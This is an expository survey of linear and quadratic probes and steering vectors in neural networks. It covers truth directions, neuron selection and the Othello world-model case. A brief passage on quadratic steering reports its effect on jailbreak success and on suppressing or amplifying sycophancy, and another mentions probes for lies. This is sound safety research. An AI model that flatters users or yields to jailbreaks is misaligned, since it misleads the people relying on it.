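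In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested whether the mean difference recovers the direction in which a network represents a concept. They used image classifiers because they could insert the concept into the images. In one experiment, they added timestamps to pictures of skin lesions and measured the true direction by comparing the activations for the same picture with and without the timestamp. Across three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine, even though the support vector machine separated the images better. Rescaling the entries beforehand brought its weights closer to the true direction, but the mean difference was still closer.

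### How far apart the directions are in language models

The angle can be much larger than 39 degrees. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt (the developer's instructions) asking for JSON and a user asking for plain prose. They tried to predict which instruction the model would follow from its activation at the last token of the prompt. On balanced data, the mean-difference probe reached an accuracy of 0.81 at its best layer, logistic regression 0.92, and LDA 0.97. A classifier that saw only a description of the prompt, such as the type of conflict and the style of wording, reached 0.80. A researcher who used only the mean difference would have concluded that the activations reveal almost nothing beyond that description, but LDA was 17 points more accurate than the description-only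 classifier.

The average absolute cosine between the mean difference and LDA's weights was 0.02, which is close to a right angle. It was 0.07 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.30 between LDA and logistic regression. This doesn't mean that the probes found unrelated features. With exact values of $\delta$ and $\Sigma$, the cosine between $\delta$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is always positive, but it can be very small. If the within-class variance is $\kappa$ times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest, a consequence of Kantorovich's inequality is that the cosine can be as low as

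$$\frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1+\kappa}.$$

The limit is 0.6 for $\kappa=9$, as in the worked example, and 0.02 for $\kappa=10{,}000$. Sampling noise probably contributed too, since Balp-Straffon and colleagues had 5,000 examples for 4,096 dimensions and used almost no shrinkage.

At the other extreme, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic regression with the mean difference for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. Three of the four average cosines between the two directions were between 0.94 and 0.99. The fourth, for honesty in Qwen, was 0.80, which the paper attributes to the greater overlap between the two classes. A heavy regularization penalty, which pulls logistic regression towards the mean difference, could also explain the high values.

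Both directions become more stable with larger samples, but the mean difference is more stable when samples are small. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) collected 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in each of English, Hausa and Yoruba, covering 25 topics. They repeatedly divided 15 of the topics into two halves, computed a sentiment direction from each half, and measured the cosine between the two. The cosine was higher for the mean difference than for logistic regression in all 23 combinations of model, language and token-averaging method that they could compare, and in 17 of them the confidence interval for the gap excluded zero. This is probably because logistic regression's weights depend on directions with little variance, which can't be estimated precisely from a few dozen pairs.

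Even the mean difference was unstable in Yoruba, with agreement between 0.10 and 0.40 at the final token, compared with 0.74 to 0.87 in English. Yet probes still predicted sentiment better than chance. In the Yoruba case with an agreement of 0.10, a logistic probe was right 62.5% of the time. Such combinations are to be expected. In the idealised setting of the previous section, with classes $\Delta$ apart and unit variance in all $d$ directions, mean differences from two independent samples of $n$ examples have a cosine of about

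$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2+4d/n}.$$

With $\Delta=2$, $d=4{,}096$ and $n=200$, the agreement is 0.05, although each probe would be right 59% of the time. Low agreement can therefore result from too little data, even if there is a single true direction. High agreement can also mislead. In one case, Said and colleagues got an agreement of 0.94 from a "sentiment" direction that was almost identical to the direction for sentence length.

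For new kinds of text, the evidence slightly favours the mean difference. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to recognise correct medical answers in textbook prose, then tested them on rewritten versions of other questions and answers. On terse clinical notes, the hardest style, the mean difference had a higher AUROC than logistic regression in all four models, by 0.07 on average. The AUROC fell by an average of 0.075 for the mean difference and 0.095 for logistic regression across all three new styles.

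Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty on logistic regression made it rely too much on textbook style. But a stronger penalty moves logistic regression towards the mean difference, so the penalty was more likely too weak. Another possible explanation, based on the correlation-flip example, is that nuisance features vary differently in clinical notes, though Mishra and colleagues didn't measure this. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of probe. When they applied the logistic probe to a different collection of medical exam questions, its AUROC fell by 0.21.

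### Adding a direction to the activations

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations as the model runs and checking whether the output changes. If the model represents truth along a direction, adding that direction to a false statement's activations should make the model treat the statement as true.

Marks and Tegmark tried this with LLaMA-2 models. Their prompts contained two labelled examples, such as a false claim that the Spanish word "fruta" means "goat", followed by a new statement for the model to label. They added or subtracted a probe's direction at the end of the new statement and measured how far the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" moved. They scored the shift so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones true, or the reverse.

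When the directions came from statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model for making the model treat false statements as true, and 0.90 for the reverse. Logistic regression scored 0.13 and 0.19, although it classified the Spanish statements about as accurately. The scores were much closer in the 70-billion-parameter model, at 0.58 and 0.89 for the mean difference and 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression. Across both models and five training sets, the mean difference scored higher in 17 of the 20 comparisons.

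However, they scaled the vectors in a way that favoured the mean difference. They chose each vector's length so that adding it would raise the average false statement's score on that vector's probe to the average true statement's score. If a probe's weights are at an angle $\varphi$ to $\delta$, the added vector has length $|\delta|\cos\varphi$, and its component along $\delta$ is only $|\delta|\cos^2\varphi$. At 39 degrees that component is 61% as long as the mean-difference vector, and at 80 degrees it is 3% as long. Logistic regression may have failed in some cases simply because its vector moved the activations too little along $\delta$.

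The successes are also hard to interpret. One training set contained no factual statements, only text with a likely or unlikely last word, yet the resulting mean difference still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Truth and likelihood are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements (0.95), so this test doesn't show whether a vector changes the model's representation of truth or of plausibility.

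Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made a fairer comparison between the two kinds of direction. They used a family of vectors,

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta,$$

which come from LDA with its covariance shrunk towards the identity matrix $I$. As $\lambda$ grows, $w_\lambda$ turns towards the mean difference. (The partly corrected probe in the table above has $\lambda=1$.) They tested 13 values of $\lambda$ and the mean difference itself on three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, for truthfulness and for sentiment. To make the pushes comparable, they adjusted the strength of each until it changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

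In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes had $\lambda$ near the average within-class variance and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out data, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between 10 and 316 times that variance, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

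The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate vector did 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. But the texts used to compute these directions differed from those used for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts, the intermediate vector's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, while the best steering direction remained closer to the mean difference than the best probe direction was. The same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations when they varied the layer. This is fairly convincing evidence that probing and steering favour different directions, but the best vector for steering still has to be found case by case.

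The mean difference has a much lower AUROC here, which seems to conflict with Marks and Tegmark's finding that it generalised about as well as logistic regression in their larger models. The datasets probably explain much of this. Many of Marks and Tegmark's statements follow fixed templates and vary little apart from their truth, so a covariance correction has little to remove. Sadeghi and Becker used answers to a wide range of questions and restaurant-style customer reviews, which vary in many ways besides the feature being probed.

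In their study of conflicting instructions, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found an even larger gap between how well a direction detects an outcome and how well it steers the model. On four of the conflicts, LDA separated the two outcomes best, but adding its direction raised the share of coherent responses that followed the system prompt only from 0.13 to 0.16, and it caused refusals and repetition. Adding the average of four logistic-regression directions, one per conflict, raised the share to 0.53. This shows that the best detector can steer badly, but they didn't test the plain mean difference, so we don't know whether it would have steered well.

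In other cases, steering with the mean difference fails. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a small model, Gemma 2-2B, 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a logistic probe separated the two with an AUROC of 1.000 on examples left out of training. The model still made up answers to most of the questions about invented things. Adding the mean difference between invented and real made it refuse less often and fabricate more.

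No covariance correction can explain this, since the vector was already a pattern. The simplest explanation is that the probe's label was whether something exists, while the desired behaviour was declining to answer. A direction that promotes words typical of refusals had a cosine of $-0.06$ with the mean difference, and it separated invented from real with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Combining a detection direction with some of the refusal direction worked better. On 30 questions with plausible-sounding invented details, refusals rose from 13% to 60%, and only one of 55 real questions was wrongly refused. These samples are small, but the reversal is a clear reason not to assume that a perfect detector can also control the behaviour.

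Separation along the mean-difference direction can still be informative about steering. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat with mean differences for 36 behaviours. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were further apart along this direction. Braun also found that different prompts gave noticeably different vectors for the same behaviour, but they worked about equally well.

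### Which claims about "the truth direction" survive

The claim that true and false statements are linearly separable holds up well across probes. In the two larger models, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons and got over 95% accuracy on Spanish translations with every fitting method they used. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give a plausible explanation of why a model would learn this separation. They trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, because distinguishing mostly true text from mostly false text helped it predict what came next.

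Whether all kinds of statement share one direction depends on the model and the data, whichever estimator is used. In a middle layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for plain and negated statements about cities were roughly perpendicular, but they lined up in later layers. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in that model, but in a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter one. Training on both a set of statements and their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets, because it weakened features that match truth in only one of the two sets.

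A statement such as "the truth direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction" means little unless the researcher says how they computed each vector. The same is true of claims about which neurons have the largest weights, because a filter can put a large weight on a neuron whose average activity is the same for true and false statements, as LDA did with the second entry in the worked example. To support the claim that a direction controls the model's answers, researchers need a steering experiment with that same vector.

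The choice of estimator can affect even the test for a single direction, in which we remove the direction and check that a fresh probe fails. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues (2023), which implies that no linear probe can beat a constant guess in expected loss once the class averages are equal. Removing the mean difference makes them equal. In the worked example, this leaves only the second entry, and a fresh probe has an AUROC of 0.5. Removing LDA's direction, $(1,-0.8)$, leaves the perpendicular direction $(0.8,1)$, along which the classes still differ, and a fresh probe reaches 0.75. A researcher who removed the LDA direction would conclude that truth has more than one direction, although in this example it has only one.

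## Gaussian probes: class-specific spread and the search for informative neurons

When two classes have the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected cross-entropy than a constant guess, but the classes may still differ in how widely their activations spread. QDA can use that difference because it estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class. Researchers have also used QDA to identify which neurons (entries of the activation) encode a property, and that work is the source of the claim that a few dozen neurons are enough to encode a grammatical feature.

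### Where the quadratic term comes from

LDA's quadratic terms cancelled because both classes had the same covariance. If each class has its own covariance $\Sigma_k$, neither those terms nor the normalising constants cancel. QDA's log-odds are

$$s(x)=\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}-\tfrac12\ln\frac{|\Sigma_1|}{|\Sigma_0|}-\tfrac12(x-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma_1^{-1}(x-\mu_1)+\tfrac12(x-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(x-\mu_0),$$

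where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant. Multiplying out the brackets leaves the quadratic term

$$-\tfrac12\,x^\top\left(\Sigma_1^{-1}-\Sigma_0^{-1}\right)x,$$

which disappears when the covariances are equal. Otherwise the boundary curves. In two dimensions it can be an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola.

In the simplest case, the activation has one entry, both classes have mean 0 and are equally common, and the variances are 1 for class 0 and 9 for class 1. The score reduces to

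$$s(x)=\tfrac49x^2-\ln 3,$$

which is zero at about 1.57 on either side of zero. QDA assigns everything between these points to class 0. It is right on 88% of class 0 and 60% of class 1, or 74% overall, and its AUROC is 0.80.

The mean difference here is zero, so neither the mean-difference probe nor LDA has a direction to use. Logistic regression with unlimited data sets its weight to zero. Any other weight gives an AUROC of 0.5, because a random example from one class is equally likely to lie above or below one from the other. (A threshold at 1.57 would still classify 62% of examples correctly, since most examples above it come from the wider class. AUROC misses this.)

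Small differences in spread can add up across entries. With a variance of 1 in one class and 1.5 in the other, a single entry gives QDA an AUROC of 0.56, but 100 independent entries of this kind give 0.98. In this case, the score depends only on the length of the activation vector. If the texts in one class produce longer vectors for an incidental reason, such as their formatting, QDA will score just as well.

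### Do real classes differ in spread?

The evidence that classes differ in spread is mixed. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared the covariances of sentence representations in GPT-OSS-20B and BERT. They kept the 50 directions with the most variance and measured how much two classes' covariance matrices differed, relative to the matrices' average size. They then shuffled the labels 1,000 times to estimate the difference expected by chance. For computer science against Shakespeare, the difference was 1.24 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.27 in BERT, far beyond the chance range. For tweets with and without hate speech, whose averages almost coincided, it was only 0.42 in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.025) and 0.49 in BERT (p = 0.13). So the spreads hardly differed in the case where modeling them could have improved most on a linear probe. But a covariance matrix in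 50 dimensions has 1,275 free entries, and they had 100 sentences per class, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

Correct and hallucinated answers seem to differ almost entirely in their average activations. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave three models correct and hallucinated answers from three datasets. Removing the mean difference reduced a linear probe's AUROC from 0.928 to 0.499. That drop doesn't rule out a difference in spread, because logistic regression with enough data sets its weights to zero once the averages are equal. The better evidence is that a multilayer perceptron, which could have used a difference in spread, came within 0.002 of logistic regression's AUROC in all nine combinations of model and dataset. These results apply to answers the researchers supplied. In a small test on answers a model generated itself,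 the mean-difference direction did no better than chance.

### The cost of a covariance matrix per class

QDA needs a covariance matrix for every class, each with about 8.4 million free entries in 4,096 dimensions. A class's estimated matrix has no inverse unless the class has more than 4,096 examples. Even the single shared matrix in LDA takes many examples to estimate. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) finds that the mean difference generally steers better than LDA, and suggests that this is because there are too few samples to estimate the covariance well.

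There are several ways to reduce the cost. Shrinkage can pull each class's covariance towards the shared one, which moves QDA towards LDA, or towards a multiple of the identity. A Bayesian prior has a similar effect. A low-rank form assumes that a class varies mainly along a few directions, with independent noise in each entry:

$$\Sigma_k = W_kW_k^\top+\Psi,$$

where $W_k$ has one column per direction and $\Psi$ is diagonal. With ten directions, this takes about 45,000 numbers instead of 8.4 million. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models the activations of language models as a mixture of many Gaussians of this form.

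### One fit for every subset of neurons

It is impossible to find the best 50 of BERT's 768 neurons by testing every set. A greedy search instead picks the single most informative neuron, then repeatedly adds the neuron that contributes the most new information. With an ordinary probe, this takes about 37,000 training runs per grammatical feature, because each candidate set needs its own probe.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, noticed that fitting a Gaussian probe once gives a properly fitted QDA probe for every subset of neurons. If a whole vector is Gaussian, any subset of its entries is Gaussian too, with the matching part of the full mean and the matching rows and columns of the full covariance. To probe neurons 3 and 17, a researcher just looks up two means, two variances and one covariance for each class.

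Linear weights don't have this property. In the correlation example from the previous section, LDA's weights were proportional to $(1,-0.8)$, and the second entry was useful only for correcting the first. If we drop the first entry, the old weight of $-0.8$ remains on an entry that is useless by itself. In the Gaussian model, that entry then contributes nothing to the score, because it has the same mean and variance in both classes.

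Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to features such as tense, number, gender and case in 36 languages. They compared the final layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. To keep the covariances invertible, they used a weak prior centred on each class's observed variances. They fitted the probe on training data, chose up to 50 neurons by log-likelihood on a second set, and measured performance on a third.

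With two neurons, fastText yielded on average 31% of the information needed to determine the label, about twice as much as BERT. At 50 neurons the gap was only 5 percentage points. Gains were small beyond about 10 neurons for fastText and about 35 for BERT. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues concluded that grammatical information is concentrated in both systems, and more so in fastText. The neuron counts are closer as shares of the whole vector, at 3% of fastText's 300 entries and 5% of BERT's.

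However, their curves could not go down. Adding a neuron cannot reduce the true information, so for each set of neurons they reported the best estimate from any of its subsets. This gives a valid lower bound, but a flat curve after 35 neurons could mean either that the other neurons add little or that the Gaussian model starts to fit badly and its raw estimate is falling.

They knew the second possibility was real. For grammatical case, in five randomly chosen languages, the raw estimates started to fall after a certain number of neurons, which they attributed to entries that are not Gaussian. They also found two fastText entries that are informative about number in Portuguese but not jointly Gaussian. The Gaussian probe had not favoured this pair, and they found it only by fitting a mixture of a Gaussian and a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. Separately, the greedy search can miss two neurons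 that are informative only in combination.

### Good neurons or a good classifier?

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used the same Gaussian probe to choose neurons and to score the choice, so a high score could reflect either the neurons or the classifier. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two. They compared three ways of ranking neurons:

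- The linear ranking trains a linear classifier and sorts neurons by the average size of their weights.
- The Gaussian ranking is the order in which the greedy search picks them.
- The probe-free ranking averages the activations for each label and sorts neurons by the gaps between these averages. With two labels, this is the mean difference, entry by entry.

They used each of the three rankings in its original and reversed order, added a random ranking, and tested all seven with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. They did this for 156 combinations of language, feature and layer, drawn from nine languages, 13 features and three layers of multilingual BERT, though not every language has all 13 features.

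In almost half of these, the results made sense. Every forward ranking beat the random one, and the random one beat every reversed one. The rest followed two unexpected patterns. In the first, with enough neurons, the Gaussian classifier did better using a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear classifier did using its own top neurons. In the second, the Gaussian classifier's accuracy levelled off early and then sometimes fell, occasionally below that of always guessing the most common label. The linear classifier then beat it even when using a random or reversed ranking. Someone who judged each ranking by its own classifier's accuracy could therefore have preferred the worst neurons to the best.

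The Gaussian classifier was usually the more accurate of the two, especially with few neurons. But once the sets of neurons were large enough, it had lower selectivity (accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on arbitrary ones) in every configuration. Antverg and Belinkov infer that it partly memorises which word has which label. Memorisation would help most with parts of speech, where pronouns, determiners and other common function words make up much of the data. Most part-of-speech configurations did show the pattern in which the Gaussian classifier won with bad neurons.

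Comparing rankings fairly requires using the same classifier for all of them. With small sets of neurons, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, but with larger sets it did better with its own. So the greedy search seems to find a few very informative neurons. The probe-free ranking usually did worse than both.

### Moving the neurons

Antverg and Belinkov then changed the neurons' values and looked at the words the model predicted. Setting neurons to zero was uninformative, since they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without affecting the output. Shifting neurons towards their average values for another label worked better. They shifted higher-ranked neurons further and counted how often the model produced the same word with a different value of the feature, such as "made" instead of "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting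 the top 50 neurons in the probe-free ranking produced the same word with a different gender 37% of the time, while zeroing 50 neurons never did.

The order of the rankings now reversed. In multilingual BERT, the probe-free ranking had the highest rate of such changes in 19 of 24 combinations of language, feature and layer. The linear ranking had the highest rate in the other five. The probe-free ranking also usually needed fewer neurons. In a second multilingual model, XLM-R, the linear and probe-free rankings were about equally good, and the Gaussian ranking was again never the best. English tense was an exception, with the linear ranking ahead in every layer of every model.

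Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the probe-free ranking is best at picking out neurons the model uses, but the test is biased towards that ranking. The shift applied to each neuron is proportional to the gap between class averages, and the probe-free ranking puts the neurons with the largest gaps first, so for a given number of neurons it tends to move the activation furthest. It also caused more errors of other kinds, as a larger shift would. A fairer test would shift the activation by the same total amount for every ranking. This bias is a less likely explanation for why the Gaussian ranking did worse than the linear one. That result fits the view that much of the Gaussian probe's accuracy comes from its classifier.

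### Dropping the Gaussian assumption

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, looked for a probe that would also work on any subset of neurons without assuming a distribution. They treat the subset $C$ as an unobserved variable and average over it:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{C}p(y\mid C,x)\,p(C).$$

The sum has $2^{768}$ terms, so in training they maximise a lower bound on the likelihood. They estimate this bound from a few sampled subsets at a time, setting the neurons outside each subset to zero. The same weights therefore have to work tolerably for any subset. In their main experiments, the classifier is linear.

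They tested it on 29 combinations of language and feature in multilingual BERT, using random subsets of neurons. In the table, information is a share of the label's entropy, so the true value lies between 0 and 1. The latent-variable figures are for the better of their two sampling schemes at small sizes.

| Neurons | Gaussian: accuracy | Gaussian: information | Latent-variable: accuracy | Latent-variable: information |
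|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | −0.15 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.80 | −1.20 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.84 | −3.97 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 250 | 0.88 | −61.7 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.88 | −414 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 768 | 0.87 | −1,067 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

The Gaussian probe is more accurate with up to 250 neurons, but its average information estimate is already negative with 10. A few very low estimates dominate these averages. With 50 neurons, the Gaussian probe still gave the higher information estimate in about 42% of comparisons.

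A quadratic score can easily produce such disasters. Suppose an entry has variance 1 in one class and 1.21 in the other, and its value is 30 in an example from the narrower class. The quadratic term adds $\tfrac12\times900\times(1-1/1.21)\approx78$ to the log-odds of the wrong class. If nothing offsets it, the loss on this example is about 113 bits. One such case in a thousand would raise the average cross-entropy by 0.11 bits while lowering accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Extreme values are a plausible problem in transformers. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) argues that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, tend to make activations heavy-tailed.

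A Gaussian probe can still be useful when the data fail a test of normality. Lee and colleagues rejected normality for both classes in all nine conditions, but the departures were mild, and shrunken LDA reached an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.952 for logistic regression.

### Is the information concentrated?

The evidence shows that a few neurons suffice for a probe, but not that only a few neurons contain the information. For six features, Stańczak and colleagues retrained a probe on each random subset of neurons. It recovered 36% of the label's entropy from 50 neurons, 70% from 250, and 81% from all 768. So a random fifteenth of the neurons gives nearly half of what the whole layer gives. The greedy search picks an efficient subset from neurons whose information overlaps heavily.

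The hallucination signal has the same structure. Lee and colleagues kept 98% of the full AUROC with 200 selected neurons, about 5% of the total, but 100 random neurons reached an AUROC of 0.84. When they repeated the selection on different portions of the data, the lists of the top 20 neurons had only four in common, so it would be a mistake to call any one list "the hallucination neurons".

The choice of probe also affects conclusions about whether languages share neurons. In the middle layer of multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov's probe-free rankings for number in Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons, compared with 13 expected by chance. Their Gaussian rankings rarely agreed across languages. Using the latent-variable probe, Stańczak and colleagues found significant overlap among the top 30 number neurons for Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic. Since two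 quite different methods found overlap, the disagreement between Gaussian rankings is more likely to come from instability in the ranking than from separate handling of each language's grammar. A researcher with only the Gaussian ranking might have concluded that the model does handle them separately.

### Quadratic probes as steering tools

More recently, quadratic probes have returned in a new role. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, use them to steer a model on truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their first theorem is the QDA score derived above. They steer by moving the activation in the direction that raises the score fastest,

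$$\nabla s(x)=\Sigma_1^{-1}(\mu_1-x)-\Sigma_0^{-1}(\mu_0-x),$$

which is a pull towards one class average and a push away from the other, each adjusted for that class's spread. If the covariances are equal, $x$ cancels and LDA's fixed direction remains. Otherwise the direction depends on where the activation already is.

They also prove that quadratic scores are the most general smooth scores for which this steering step is an affine function of $x$ (a matrix times $x$ plus a constant). Engineers can therefore merge the step into a neighbouring linear layer in advance, so the steered model runs as fast as the original. The merge isn't exact when steering the residual stream, because the skip connection has no weights to modify.

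For the quadratic term they mostly use a low-rank matrix, $\tfrac12(UV^\top+VU^\top)$, trained with the logistic loss. At rank 1 and 4,096 dimensions, the probe has 12,289 parameters. They also fit a fully Gaussian version with shrinkage, but the table shows the low-rank version. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests a similar low-rank quadratic probe on lies.

| Steering test | Linear probe | Mean difference | Quadratic probe |
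|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful × informative, Llama-2-7B (higher is better) | 13.3% | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Truthful × informative, Gemma-3-12B (higher is better) | 16.0% | 16.4% | 20.7% |
| Success of TAP jailbreaks (lower is better) | 4.4 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Success of GPTFuzz jailbreaks (lower is better) | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Change in sycophancy when suppressing it | −0.036 | −0.040 | −0.078 |
| Change in sycophancy when increasing it | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.032 |

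The quadratic probe improves truthfulness slightly more than the mean difference does in Llama, and by a larger margin in Gemma. On jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), it only matches or slightly beats the better of the two fixed directions. Its effects on sycophancy are several times larger than the linear probe's, but still small on a scale where the maximum change in probability is 1. The fully Gaussian version suppressed sycophancy less (−0.056) and increased it about as much (0.033).

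To find the source of the gain in truthfulness, Zhu and Khalili replaced the quadratic probe's direction, which changes with each activation, with its average over the training data. In Llama, the combined score fell from 20.4% to 13.5%, almost exactly the linear probe's level. The gain therefore came from adapting the push to each activation rather than from a better fixed direction.

The quadratic probes had no advantage over the linear probe in detecting harmful prompts. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.997, and the quadratic ones had 0.992, 0.980 and 0.996 at ranks 1, 2 and 4. Accuracy was 93% for the linear probe and between 89% and 95% for the quadratic ones. Because the linear probe's AUROC was already so close to 1, a curved boundary could barely improve on it, so this comparison doesn't show whether class-specific spread matters for properties that are harder to detect.

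## Linear probes and features that are not linear

A linear probe can get the same low score for three different reasons. The activations may lack the information, they may encode it in a form that no weighted sum can recover, or the researcher's labels may mix two variables that the model represents separately.

### Four points

Suppose a network stores two yes/no features in two entries of its activation, and the label is their exclusive or, which is "yes" when exactly one feature is on. The positive examples are at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the negative ones are at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. If a linear score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ is above zero at both positive points, adding the two scores gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$. If it is below zero at both negative points, adding those scores gives $w_1+w_2+2b<0$. These inequalities contradict each other, so no straight line separates the classes.

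Now add a third entry equal to the product $x_1x_2$. The score

$$s = x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2-\tfrac12$$

is $+\tfrac12$ at both positive points and $-\tfrac12$ at both negative ones, and it is a weighted sum of the three entries. Whether a linear probe can read the exclusive or therefore depends on whether the network has already computed the product.

If the four points are equally common, the class averages coincide and every weighted sum has an AUROC of 0.5. A linear probe can still classify three of the four points correctly by predicting "yes" whenever at least one feature is on, so 75% accuracy on such a label isn't evidence that the network has computed it. QDA succeeds because the two features are negatively correlated in the "yes" class and positively correlated in the "no" class. A multilayer perceptron needs only two ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive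 ones unchanged. Together they compute $|x_1-x_2|$, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

A researcher can also keep the linear probe and change the labels, since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each linearly readable.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played, and it learned to predict a legal next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

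To test whether the network tracked the board, they trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. The best linear probe, at any layer, was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. A two-layer perceptron was wrong on only 1.7%, compared with 25.4% when the network had random weights. The linear probe had learned very little about colour. About half the squares are occupied in an average position, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be wrong on about a quarter of squares.

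Li and colleagues also used gradient descent to change the activations until the perceptron classified a particular disc as the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board, with 0.12 errors per position instead of 2.68. They concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes how one neuron led to a different answer. It responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2, but only on odd-numbered moves. On even-numbered moves it responded to the opposite colours. The network seemed to represent whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, which makes sense because the rules are the same for both players.

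This makes the colour label an exclusive or of two features, as in the four-point example. Let $x_1=1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move, and $x_2=1$ if that player is white. The disc is black when exactly one of these is 1. Nanda speculates that the perceptron read both features and combined them. A linear probe trained only on odd-numbered moves was almost perfect, and it transferred reasonably well to even-numbered moves once he flipped its answers.

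Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then measured the effect of relabelling the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty". The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Two-layer perceptron | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
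| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

Linear interventions also worked. Adding a probe's direction to the activations at each layer changed a disc's owner with 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the gradient method. Removing a disc produced 0.02 errors per position with the linear method and 0.11 with the gradient method.

Both papers used the same model weights. The original error rates are still correct, and colour is not linearly readable across all moves. The mistake was to infer the form of the model's representation from labels the researchers had chosen. The success of the earlier interventions didn't rule this mistake out, because the player to move is fixed in any one position. Changing a disc from black to white therefore also changes its owner, so interventions using the perceptron could change the feature the model represents even though the perceptron was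 trained to predict colour.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compared the two labellings on a newly trained network and also found that the new labelling was linearly readable, even in a single-layer model. But the choice between labellings isn't always so clear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects, for use in Newton's law of gravitation. A researcher could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

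### A hidden country and a grammatical tree

Some features cannot be made linear by any obvious relabelling. In 2026 BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, set a puzzle about a small text classifier that detects eight features, such as whether a text mentions food, a person or a country. Logistic regression on a hidden layer with 64 entries had an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the features. For "country" its AUROC was 0.487, while a small multilayer perceptron reached 0.987.

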